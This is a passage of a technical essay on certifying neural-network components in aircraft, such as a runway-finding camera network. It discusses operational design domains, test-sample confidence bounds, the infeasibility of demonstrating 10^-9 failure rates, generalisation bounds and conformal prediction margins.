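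The authors used an existing public set of images from a flight simulator, taken once a second from the right wing of a Cessna 208B on one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. The set has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally among morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The networks, also public, differ in the conditions they were trained on. The table gives their losses, which combine the squared errors of the two outputs. A lower loss is better.

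| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained only on daytime images is useless at night. A network trained on all four conditions does much better and even beats the night-only network on night images, but its night loss is still four to six times its daytime losses. Its average loss also depends on the mix of conditions. The average is about 6.4 when the four conditions are equally common, 3.9 for an operator that makes 5% of its landings at night, and 9.5 for one that makes half of them at night.

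These numbers cannot show whether the network is good enough, because the listed requirements set no limit on the error. The requirements also do not mention the sideways distance, although the flight management system uses it. The loss adds errors in position to errors in angle, so engineers cannot convert it into metres from the centreline. The low-level requirement is difficult to verify because it covers only "known" variations and does not state how much augmentation is enough. The authors call this requirement notional and leave its quality out of scope. The study therefore shows how to organise requirements for a level A network, but it does not show that this network could meet them.

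### Intent, correctness and innocuity

To argue that such a component is safe, Paul and colleagues use the Overarching Properties. The FAA and NASA are considering these as the basis of an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have all three properties:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely express what the people who need the product want it to do.
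- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The A320 accident at Warsaw was a failure of intent, since the spoiler software met a requirement that did not suit the landing. In the study, the argument for intent also covers the training data, because the data largely determine what the network will do. The data must match the foreseeable conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. The argument for correctness covers training and the separate test data, which engineers use to check the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. Other software and hardware can still follow the existing standards.

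In the study, innocuity replaces structural coverage as the way to find unintended functions. Engineers cannot match the parts of a network with requirements, so they have to identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect and control each one with a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output. According to the study, if they succeed, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever it does internally.

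The reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the list of failures being complete. Innocuity can only address failures that somebody has thought of or observed, whereas structural coverage can reveal code that nobody expected, because a tool runs the finished program. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified all the failure conditions of a system operating in the real world. They also leave open three questions that a safety case at level A would need to answer: how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to define unfamiliar images for the filter, and how to test efficiently whether data are representative.

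### Factors that nobody listed

VerticalCAS is the easy case because the ODD parameters are the network's inputs. The inputs to a camera-based network are pixels, which an ODD describes only indirectly. Two images can have the same distance, visibility, surface and sun angle but differ in tyre marks, shadows, puddles, parked aircraft or dirt on the lens. Engineers can add parameters for these, but they cannot know when the list is complete.

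Earlier examples suggest that unlisted factors matter. Slightly darkening a road image made a steering network turn into the guardrail, and Daedalean's network had biased errors on one particular runway. An ODD could include brightness, but no one could have listed the features that made that runway difficult without knowing what they were.

Engineers can look for factors missing from the ODD by examining the failures within each cell. If the ODD captured everything that mattered, these failures would be scattered among flights and airports, so if most come from one airport, the ODD is probably missing something about it. This check works only if the test data contain the missing factor.

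Testing on a random sample of real approaches is therefore better than writing a longer list of conditions. The sample will include tyre marks and dirty lenses in their natural proportions, even if no one thought to list them, whereas simulated images contain only what a programmer put in. But real approaches are expensive to collect, and a random sample will include few examples of rare conditions. Engineers therefore still need the operational design domain (ODD) to identify those conditions and decide where to prohibit use.

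Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe a "semantic gap" in autonomous systems, where the normal conditions for fully specifying the intended function are absent. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) relates this gap to statistics through a hierarchy of uncertainty. The lowest level is ordinary chance and the confidence interval around a measurement. Above it are doubts about whether the evidence is complete, and then about whether anyone understands what produces the outcomes. A probability is meaningful only if people know the possible outcomes and what generates them. A confidence bound on a runway finder's error rate therefore accounts for chance in the test sample, but not for the possibility that the sample came from the wrong mix of conditions.

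Conventional software has the same problem to a lesser degree. No coverage report would have revealed the situation at Warsaw. However, the spoiler rule depended on a few measurements that engineers could list and discuss, while nobody can write a complete description of how a runway looks. Burton and Herd cite a simple learned function for which engineers produced a convincing safety argument, because they could establish the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. The problem is therefore more serious for networks that process camera images than for networks with a few numerical inputs.

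Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case needs qualitative arguments as well as measurements, and that engineers should keep refining it after the system enters service. For a runway finder, that refinement would mean comparing images from service with the ODD and its frequencies, and reopening the safety assessment when an airline begins flying to airports unlike those in the test data. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, propose combining several extensions to conventional assurance, and claim only that these may help reduce the gaps.

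## What a test sample can prove about an error rate

Once engineers have set a limit on how often a learned component may fail and collected test data that match its operating conditions, they can use a confidence bound to work out how many tests are enough. A confidence bound is a limit calculated from test results that covers the true error rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

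### A test with no failures

Suppose a runway finder fails on a share *p* of approaches, and testers draw *n* approaches at random from those it will meet in service. It succeeds on each one with probability 1 − *p*, so it succeeds on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a component that fails more often than the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing. They therefore put the limit in place of *p* and solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05:

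*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Showing that the runway finder fails on fewer than one approach in 1,000 takes 2,995 approaches without a failure. The same formula applies to failures per flight hour if the failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

| Limit per flight hour | Severity class | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running non-stop | 100 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
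|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 2,995 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | About 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | About 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | About 3 billion | 340,000 years | 10,000 years |

Rushby's estimate of 114,000 years for the last row assumed only one billion hours of testing. A component that fails once per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so a failure-free test of that length gives 63% confidence. The 4.6 billion hours in IEC 61508 come from the same formula at 99% confidence.

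A component is normally given only part of the allowance for a failure condition, so it needs more tests. Showing that it meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, derived earlier from the target for a major failure condition, takes 1.5 million approaches without a failure. A test aircraft flying ten approaches an hour would need 17 years of non-stop flying. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each making four approaches a day, could record that many in about a year while the crews flew without using the network. Showing that the sign reader meets its limit of one failure in 5,000 taxi operations takes 14,978 operations without a failure, but 29 independent images without a miss are enough to show that its network misses at most 10% of images.

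### A test with some failures

If the component fails *k* times in *n* tests, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

sum, for *i* from 0 to *k*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

With *k* = 0, this becomes the formula for a test without failures. The table gives the number of tests that would support a limit of one failure in 1,000.

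| Failures in the test | Tests needed | Failure rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 0.021% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 0.032% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 0.048% |
| 10 | About 17,000 | 0.059% |

A good component is more likely to pass a longer test that allows some failures than a shorter one that allows none. A runway finder that fails on one approach in 2,000 has half the error rate the limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a failure. It has about a 77% chance of failing no more than ten times in 17,000 approaches.

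Testers have to choose the plan in advance. Suppose they plan to run 2,995 tests, but after seeing one failure they extend the test to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. A component exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue for machine learning from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA that uses this kind of calculation. In the paper's example, a classifier must be right at least 90% of the time. It gets 94 of 100 test cases right but does not pass, because its true accuracy could be as low as 88.5%. With 188 of 200 right, also 94%, the lower bound is 90.4% and it passes.

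### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that a passing component meets its limit. Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 runway finders to the 2,995-approach test. A hundred are excellent and fail once in 100,000 approaches, while the other 900 are slightly worse than the limit of one in 1,000. About 97 of the excellent ones pass, and so do about 45 of the others. Nearly a third of the finders that passed therefore fail more often than the limit allows. If most of the submitted finders had been excellent, that share would have been much smaller.

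Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call the classical interpretation "rather contrived" because it refers to a set of hypothetical tests. They prefer Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with test results. If the assessor initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, 2,994 tests without a failure, one fewer than the classical method requires, give a 95% probability that the rate is below one in 1,000. Under that prior, a rate below one in 1,000 had only a 0.1% chance before testing, and an assessor with a different prior would reach a different probability from the same results.

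### Images from the same approach

The formulas assume that every test is an independent draw. A camera taking ten images a second produces 2,995 images in about five minutes, which might cover five approaches. Because errors within an approach tend to occur together, engineers should count approaches rather than images. Five approaches without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the network fails on at most about 45% of approaches, since 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

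The approaches may also depend on each other. If the network fails at particular runways, landing at the same runway repeatedly adds little evidence. A test of 2,995 approaches to ten randomly chosen runways is a sample of ten runways, and if the network never fails, the test shows that it fails at no more than 26% of runways. This limit matters less for an airline that will use the system only at those ten. The 26,396 test images used by Paul and colleagues all show one runway, so even a perfect score would show only that the network fails at no more than 95% of runways.

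### Using a test set more than once

A developer whose network fails the test will probably improve it and try again. If ten networks are exactly at the limit and their errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass a test at 95% confidence. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction for repeated tests, which divides the permitted 5% chance of wrongly passing among them. Each of ten attempts then has to pass at 99.5% confidence, which requires 5,296 approaches without a failure instead of 2,995.

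This correction is enough only if the developers learn nothing from each attempt except that the network failed. If they learn more, they need a new test set. No correction is needed when a network has to pass both a test for missed runways and a test for false detections. A network that misses too many runways still has at most a 5% chance of passing the first test, and the second test cannot increase its chance of approval.

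Splitting images from the same landing approach between the training and test data also makes a network look better than it is. Schweighofer and colleagues give a medical example, a pneumonia detector that scored worse once its developers stopped splitting each patient's X-rays between the training and validation data.

### Wrong reference answers

Each test result depends on a reference answer, and some reference answers are wrong. If 0.2% are wrong, as in the handwritten digits that the MLEAP team checked, a perfect network would appear to fail about six times in 2,995 tests and would have a 0.25% chance of passing with no failures. The engineers would probably inspect those cases and correct the reference answers.

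That inspection would miss errors that the network and the labels share. If these make up half of all real failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving the labels from a separate source, such as a precise satellite position recorded during the approach, instead of asking people to mark the runway in the same images.

### When operating conditions differ from the test

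A bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test sample. If engineers know how often each condition occurs in the test and in service, they can calculate how much worse the error rate could become. Let *r* be the largest ratio, over all conditions, of the frequency in operation to the frequency in the test:

error rate in operation = sum, over all conditions *x*, of P_operation(*x*) × (error rate in *x*)
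≤ *r* × sum, over all conditions *x*, of P_test(*x*) × (error rate in *x*)
= *r* × error rate in the test

Suppose rain at dusk makes up 1% of the test approaches but 10% of an airline's approaches. Then *r* is 10, and a bound of one failure in 1,000 becomes one in 100. This worst case occurs only if the network makes all its errors in rain at dusk. The runway finder in the earlier example, which failed on 0.1% of approaches in clear daylight and 5% in rain at dusk, would have about four times the error rate on the airline's approaches that it had in the test.

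The formula gives no bound if the test leaves out a condition that occurs in service, because the ratio is then infinite. If snow never appears in the test but covers the runway on 0.5% of an airline's approaches, the network could fail on every snowy approach and add 0.5 percentage points to the error rate.

Engineers can avoid relying on how often each condition occurs by testing each one separately. If the network completes 2,995 approaches in clear daylight and another 2,995 in rain at dusk without a failure, the limit of one in 1,000 holds for any mix of the two. Testing ten conditions this way would take about 30,000 approaches, and the results would not cover a condition that nobody has listed.

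### Simulated approaches

A simulator can generate 300,000 approaches cheaply, but a bound from simulated tests applies only to the simulator's images. To extend it to real approaches, engineers need the ratio *r* between real and simulated conditions and the share *u* of real approaches that contain something the simulator cannot produce:

error rate in operation ≤ *r* × error rate in simulation + *u*

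If one real approach in 1,000 has a feature missing from the simulator, such as thick rubber over the markings, *u* is 10⁻³, and no amount of simulated testing can bring the bound below that. To show that *u* is below 10⁻⁵, engineers would need to check about 300,000 real approaches and find no such feature, the same number they would need to test the network directly. Simulation helps find failures and cover rare combinations, but it cannot replace a large real sample in a statistical argument.

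### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Two 1993 papers on ordinary software established the standard argument that testing cannot support the most demanding targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli model a program that receives a stream of inputs and has a fixed probability of failing on each. For a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight means failing on no more than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. The mean time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one unit would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and a test of 10,000 units would take 114 years.

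One possible way around the problem is a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's failure rate from how the rate has fallen as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to experimental data on six programs. For the first, it predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times, because the remaining faults caused failures less often, so each repair reduced the failure rate by less.

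These models are even less suitable for neural networks. A programmer who fixes a bug changes a few lines, although Littlewood and Strigini warn that even this can introduce a new fault. Retraining may change every weight, so tests of the old network are weak evidence about the new one.

Another possibility is to run several programs written by separate teams and have them vote. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, but they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly assume the versions fail independently.

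They acknowledge one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing to reach the same target, and a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years. Running tests on many computers at once could shorten this further. They consider the exception irrelevant to flight control, which needs ten or more inputs a second, and add that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

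A frozen network for finding runways comes closer to this exception than a flight control program does. If engineers count each approach as one input, the network receives one every hour or two, and a large computer could replay a recorded approach in a fraction of a second. The main obstacle is therefore the supply of different real approaches with reliable reference answers, rather than computing time. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), all the aeroplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights in service. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per approach takes three billion approaches, more than the whole type will make.

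Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion when they revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and reference answers could be trusted.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also give the argument in Bayesian form. If an assessor knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

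*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a 1,000-hour test has to believe in roughly that chance before the test starts.

One possible source of a strong prior is the record of the development method. If *n* earlier products made in the same way have all met their targets, and the assessor had no previous opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next product will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is well short of near certainty. Nobody could also know that the earlier products had met a target of 10⁻⁹ until they had flown for billions of hours.

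Engineers can also test a product under harsher conditions than it will meet in service. Littlewood and Strigini consider this useful for mechanical parts but not for software, which usually has no identifiable source of stress and can fail on one input while working on similar ones. A camera network does have obvious sources of stress, such as fog and low sun, so a good record in fog is some reason to expect a good record in clear air. But the steering network turned the car into the guardrail after a slight darkening of the image, which suggests that this inference is not safe for a large network.

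Conservative Bayesian inference is a more recent approach. An assessor who has examined a program's design states only how confident they are that it contains no faults, and assumes the worst about everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if the assessor is 95% confident, *n* hours without a failure make it likely that the program will run for another 10*n* hours without one. The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If the program does have a fault that causes λ failures per hour, the chance of surviving another 10*n* hours is

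[0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−11λ*n*)] / [0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λ*n*)]

Even in the worst case, a fault that causes about one failure every 4*n* hours, the chance is 96%. Without a prior, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 9%.

Most of this improvement comes from the prior rather than the test, so the method is only as good as the evidence for the prior. An assessor who is 95% sure that the program has no faults already gives it at least a 95% chance of never failing, and the test raises the chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours by little more than one percentage point.

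Bloomfield and Rushby combine it with a second idea, called bootstrapping. In its first year, a new type of aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours, so the manufacturer needs 10,000 hours of testing to support confidence in that year. The first year's flying then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Philip Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but consider the extra risk justified if there was good reason for confidence at the start.

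Neither idea helps much with a camera-based network. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to gain the required understanding of a machine-learning design. Conservative Bayesian inference, in the form described here, starts from the belief that the program may be free of faults, but no one can reasonably believe that a network reading camera images never makes a mistake. An assessor could start instead from the belief that the network's error rate is very low, but would need evidence for that belief, and the test was meant to provide that evidence.

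### Claiming less

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the reliability requirement to a level that tests can show or give up trying to demonstrate it by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggested designing the surrounding system so that no computer needs to be that reliable. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which a safety assessment could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing to that limit takes 29,956 demands without a failure.

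Other authors later quoted Littlewood and Strigini as having set a universal limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. The two denied this in 2011. They wrote that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing its developers can afford. They also rejected the use of their argument to defend existing avionics standards. In their view, because 10⁻⁹ cannot be demonstrated, people should admit that they have limited confidence in a system before it enters service.

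Smaller claims are realistic for some aircraft components. A runway finder could reach its target with a few thousand hours of flying if its failure would be minor, or a few hundred thousand if its failure would be major, though both figures must be multiplied to allow for the component's share of the permitted failure rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Ashmore therefore does not expect standards to require such measurement, and warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that even a claim of 10⁻³ is demanding, because testers must sample real operating conditions accurately, judge every result correctly and show that the future will resemble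 the past.

### Recent proposals to certify by testing

The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue makes modest claims and focuses on the sample. Auditors require a written definition of the application domain that covers how the data arise in practice, the technical conditions for recording them, and a sampling procedure that an outsider could repeat. Developers must set minimum performance levels from a risk analysis, and the network must then pass a statistical test on independent samples.

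Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme has a weakness because readers will interpret the written definition differently. They resolve this with an "average informed user", a concept borrowed from legal standards for judging product information. The test's arithmetic is exact, but the population it applies to is defined in words. For a runway finder, "wet runway" could cover anything from a damp surface to standing water, and the finder's error rate could be very different on each.

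*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which regulators would certify high-risk AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. The developer then shows by sampling that the system meets the limit, without having to reveal its internal design. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a camera, with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour taken from aviation.

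To verify the network, the developer selects images that it classifies correctly and makes many altered copies of each, simulating effects such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The developer then records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer on each copy. If an image's scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, the developer uses the tail of that distribution to calculate the probability of an error on that image. Finally, the developer averages these probabilities over all the images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true average.

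Levy and Perl note that the inequality allows a developer to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure for their example. For a margin *t* at 99% confidence, the formula is

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion images, which would take less than an hour and a half at the same rate. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images because it allows for the largest possible variation in the results, however rare failures are. Levy and Perl concede that the method is very conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

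Besides the problem of sample size, the method starts from correctly classified images, so it measures whether small disturbances would change a right answer and leaves out the images that the network gets wrong to begin with. A network that misses every pedestrian in snow could still get a certificate. The limit is also per hour, while the calculated probability is per image, and a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

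The normal distribution is also hard to justify at this level. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a value about six standard deviations from the average, and a check on a few thousand scores cannot show how the distribution behaves there. As evidence of accuracy, Levy and Perl report that the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figure in a test on a language model. An error of that size is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. They describe the braking system as a proof of concept and leave a trial on a real system to future work.

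## Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction

A test on held-out images does not use the much larger training set, and it produces a single error rate for the whole operating domain. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network may do on unseen images than on its training images, so a tight bound would let the training images serve as evidence. Conformal prediction adds a margin to each of the network's answers, sized so that the true value falls inside it at a chosen rate.

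### Why a good training score proves so little

A network that gives the right answer for every training image may have learned to find runways, or it may have memorised the images. The difference between its true error rate and its error rate on the training images is the generalisation gap. The simplest bound on the gap depends on how many different networks training could have produced:

gap ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)]

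- *H* is the set of all networks that the training program could have chosen, and |H| is the number of networks in it.
- *n* is the number of independent training images.
- δ is the probability that an unlucky draw of images makes the bound false, for example 0.05 for 95% confidence.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl also use. If engineers fix a network before seeing the images, the probability that its error rate on *n* images is more than *t* below its true error rate is at most e^(−2*nt*²). But training searches *H* for a network that does well on those images. The probability that at least one network in *H* has an error rate on the images more than *t* below its true error rate is at most |H| × e^(−2*nt*²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *t* gives the formula.

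Suppose a runway finder has a million weights, each an 8-bit number with 256 possible values. Then |H| is 256 to the power of one million, and ln|H| is about 5.5 million. With a million training images and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is √(5.5 million / 2 million), or about 1.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Lowering the confidence level would not help, because ln(1/δ) adds only 3 to the 5.5 million.

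The same inequality also covers held-out tests. If engineers test one finished network on new images, *H* contains one network and ln|H| is zero.

| What the engineers evaluate | ln of the number of networks | Images needed for a gap of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One finished network, on held-out images | 0 | 15,000 |
| 100 finished networks, on the same held-out images | 4.6 | 38,000 |
| A network with 1,000 8-bit weights, on its training images | 5,500 | 28 million |
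| A network with a million 8-bit weights, on its training images | 5.5 million | 28 billion |

A developer with a million images could set aside 15,000 of them (1.5%) for testing and learn more about the finished network than by applying the bound to the rest. The comparison even favours the bound, because a million training images, at 600 per approach, come from only about 1,700 approaches.

The second row is the Bonferroni correction again, and for 100 candidates it requires about two and a half times as many images. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set without careful control can invalidate the guarantee.

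A better theory could lower the figures in the last two rows, but showing that the error rate is below *p* would still take about 3/*p* independent images without an error, as it does in a held-out test.

### Bounds that look at the trained network

The full MLEAP project report, published by EASA, reviews many other bounds. Most include a term for the model's complexity divided by the number of training examples, and they differ in how they measure complexity.

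An older measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For ordinary feedforward networks it grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers, so it would be about ten million for a ten-layer network with a million weights. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, takes the data into account by measuring how well the class of models can fit random labels. According to the report, both are too high for deep networks to give much practical guidance. A network large enough to memorise a million images with random labels would get a perfect training score even if there were nothing to learn, so a perfect training score on real labels is little evidence by itself that the network will perform well on new images.

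Newer bounds consider which network training actually produced. In the PAC-Bayes approach (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), engineers choose a probability distribution *P* over the possible weights before training. After training they choose a second distribution, *Q*, concentrated around the weights that training found. A common form of the bound is

average gap ≤ √[(D(Q‖P) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / (2*n*)]

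D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Stefani and colleagues used to compare data with a target distribution. Here it measures how far training moved the weights from what the engineers expected beforehand. With a million images and δ = 0.05, a limit of 0.01 requires a divergence of at most about 189, or roughly 270 bits, while the weights take up eight million bits. The bound also applies to the average of many networks drawn at random from *Q*, whereas an aircraft carries one frozen network. Versions for a single network exist but need further conditions on its weights.

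Compression bounds rest on a similar idea. If engineers can shrink the network to *b* bits, using a coding method and size fixed in advance, |H| falls to 2ᵇ. Shrinking the million-weight network 80-fold, to 100,000 bits, would reduce the limit on the gap from 1.7 to 0.19. A limit of 0.01 would require a network of about 280 bits, the size of 35 of the original weights. The limit applies to the shrunken network, so the manufacturer must either install that one or show that the two behave alike.

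Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it limits the error rate to below 100%. According to *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024), the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks came from using knowledge of how the training method works to choose the prior distribution. These bounds were a theoretical advance, but a limit of 19% is also non-vacuous, and no regulator could accept it for a runway finder whose permitted failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per approach.

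### What the European projects proposed and found

EASA and Daedalean examined generalisation in their first CoDANN report, published in March 2020. According to Cima and colleagues, the report proposed that engineers evaluate the finished network on test data, work out what performance they can guarantee on unseen data, and pass that guarantee and the known failure cases to the safety assessment. Monitoring and filtering in flight would support the guarantee. Cima and colleagues add that it is essential to check whether inputs in flight come from the expected distribution, because the guarantee applies only to data from that distribution.

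The 2020 report also classified the known bounds, and the MLEAP team used this classification to choose which ones to try. The team calculated them first for small image classifiers and then for three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. The executive summary of the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) says the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks, which gave the team confidence that the behaviour seen on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive.

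This agrees with the arithmetic for 1,000 and a million weights. It also means that the bounds work best on problems where engineers have other ways to check a network. The collision-avoidance network imitates a set of lookup tables with a few numerical inputs, so engineers can compare its output with every entry in the tables. They can't check networks for photographs or speech this way.

The bounds also behaved differently from one network architecture to another, so the team could not draw general conclusions from any one of them. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose between two networks would tend to pick the worse one. The MLEAP Consortium concluded that bounds depend on assumptions about the quality of the data and that developers should supplement them with statistical tests, simulation, error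 analysis and conformal prediction.

### Adding a margin to each answer

Suppose the runway finder estimates the aeroplane's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and engineers want a margin around that estimate that contains the true distance 99% of the time. The usual method is split conformal prediction, which sets the margin using calibration data kept separate from the training data. With 999 calibration cases, it works as follows.

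1. The engineers train the network and freeze it.
2. They collect 999 new images with known distances, each from a different approach in the intended operating conditions.
3. For each image they calculate a score, here the size of the network's error in metres.
4. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. Suppose it is 2.4 metres.
5. In flight, the system reports the network's answer plus or minus 2.4 metres.

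The method assumes that the new image in flight is exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places among the 999 calibration scores, and in 990 of those places it is no larger than the 990th smallest. This holds for any error distribution and any quality of network, although a poor network gets a wide margin.

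With a fixed margin, the result is little more than a held-out test that estimates the size of the error instead of checking it against a limit. The estimate can still help the engineers who design the autopilot, because they need to know how large an error it must tolerate.

The margin can also vary from image to image. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from any rough estimate *u* of the network's uncertainty about an input. The score becomes the actual error minus *u*, and the margin becomes *u* plus the 990th smallest score. If the estimate is 0.5 metres in clear air and 4 metres in fog, and the 990th smallest score is 0.6 metres, the margins are 1.1 and 4.6 metres. If the estimate is bad, 99% coverage still holds on average, but the margins are too wide for some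 images and too narrow for others.

Low miss rates require many calibration cases. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99, because with fewer the required position in the ranked scores lies beyond the largest score and the margin is infinite. A miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ requires at least 499,999. The guarantee applies to a single image, but an approach contains hundreds. Engineers could use the largest error during an approach as the score, so that the margin covers all its images together.

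### An unlucky calibration set

The 99% in the example is an average over all the sets of 999 images that the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show how much the result varies. If the engineers use the *m*th smallest of *N* scores, the coverage, meaning the share of future cases that fall inside the margin, follows a known distribution:

coverage ~ Beta(*m*, *N* − *m* + 1)

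When the margin is set to the 990th smallest of 999 calibration scores, its coverage averages 99% over calibration sets. However, about 46% of calibration sets would give a margin that misses more than 1% of the time, and 5% would give one that misses more than about 1.6% of the time.

Coverage varies much more with smaller calibration sets. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that around 46% of margins had true coverage below 90% and around 10% had true coverage below 86%. The usual guarantee still holds, since average coverage is between 90% and 91%, but it is of little use to a manufacturer whose one margin covers 85%.

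*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises the same objection. Researchers often justify conformal prediction by noting that its guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but the paper questions whether this has any clinical relevance when an unlucky set can give poor coverage.

Engineers can fix this by requiring a minimum coverage with a stated confidence, which means choosing a larger score. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage from 100 cases, they need the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. To be 95% confident of at least 99% coverage from 999 cases, they need the 995th instead of the 990th. This widens the margins, and Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that they may be too wide to be informative. The difference between the two methods shrinks toward zero as calibration sets grow.

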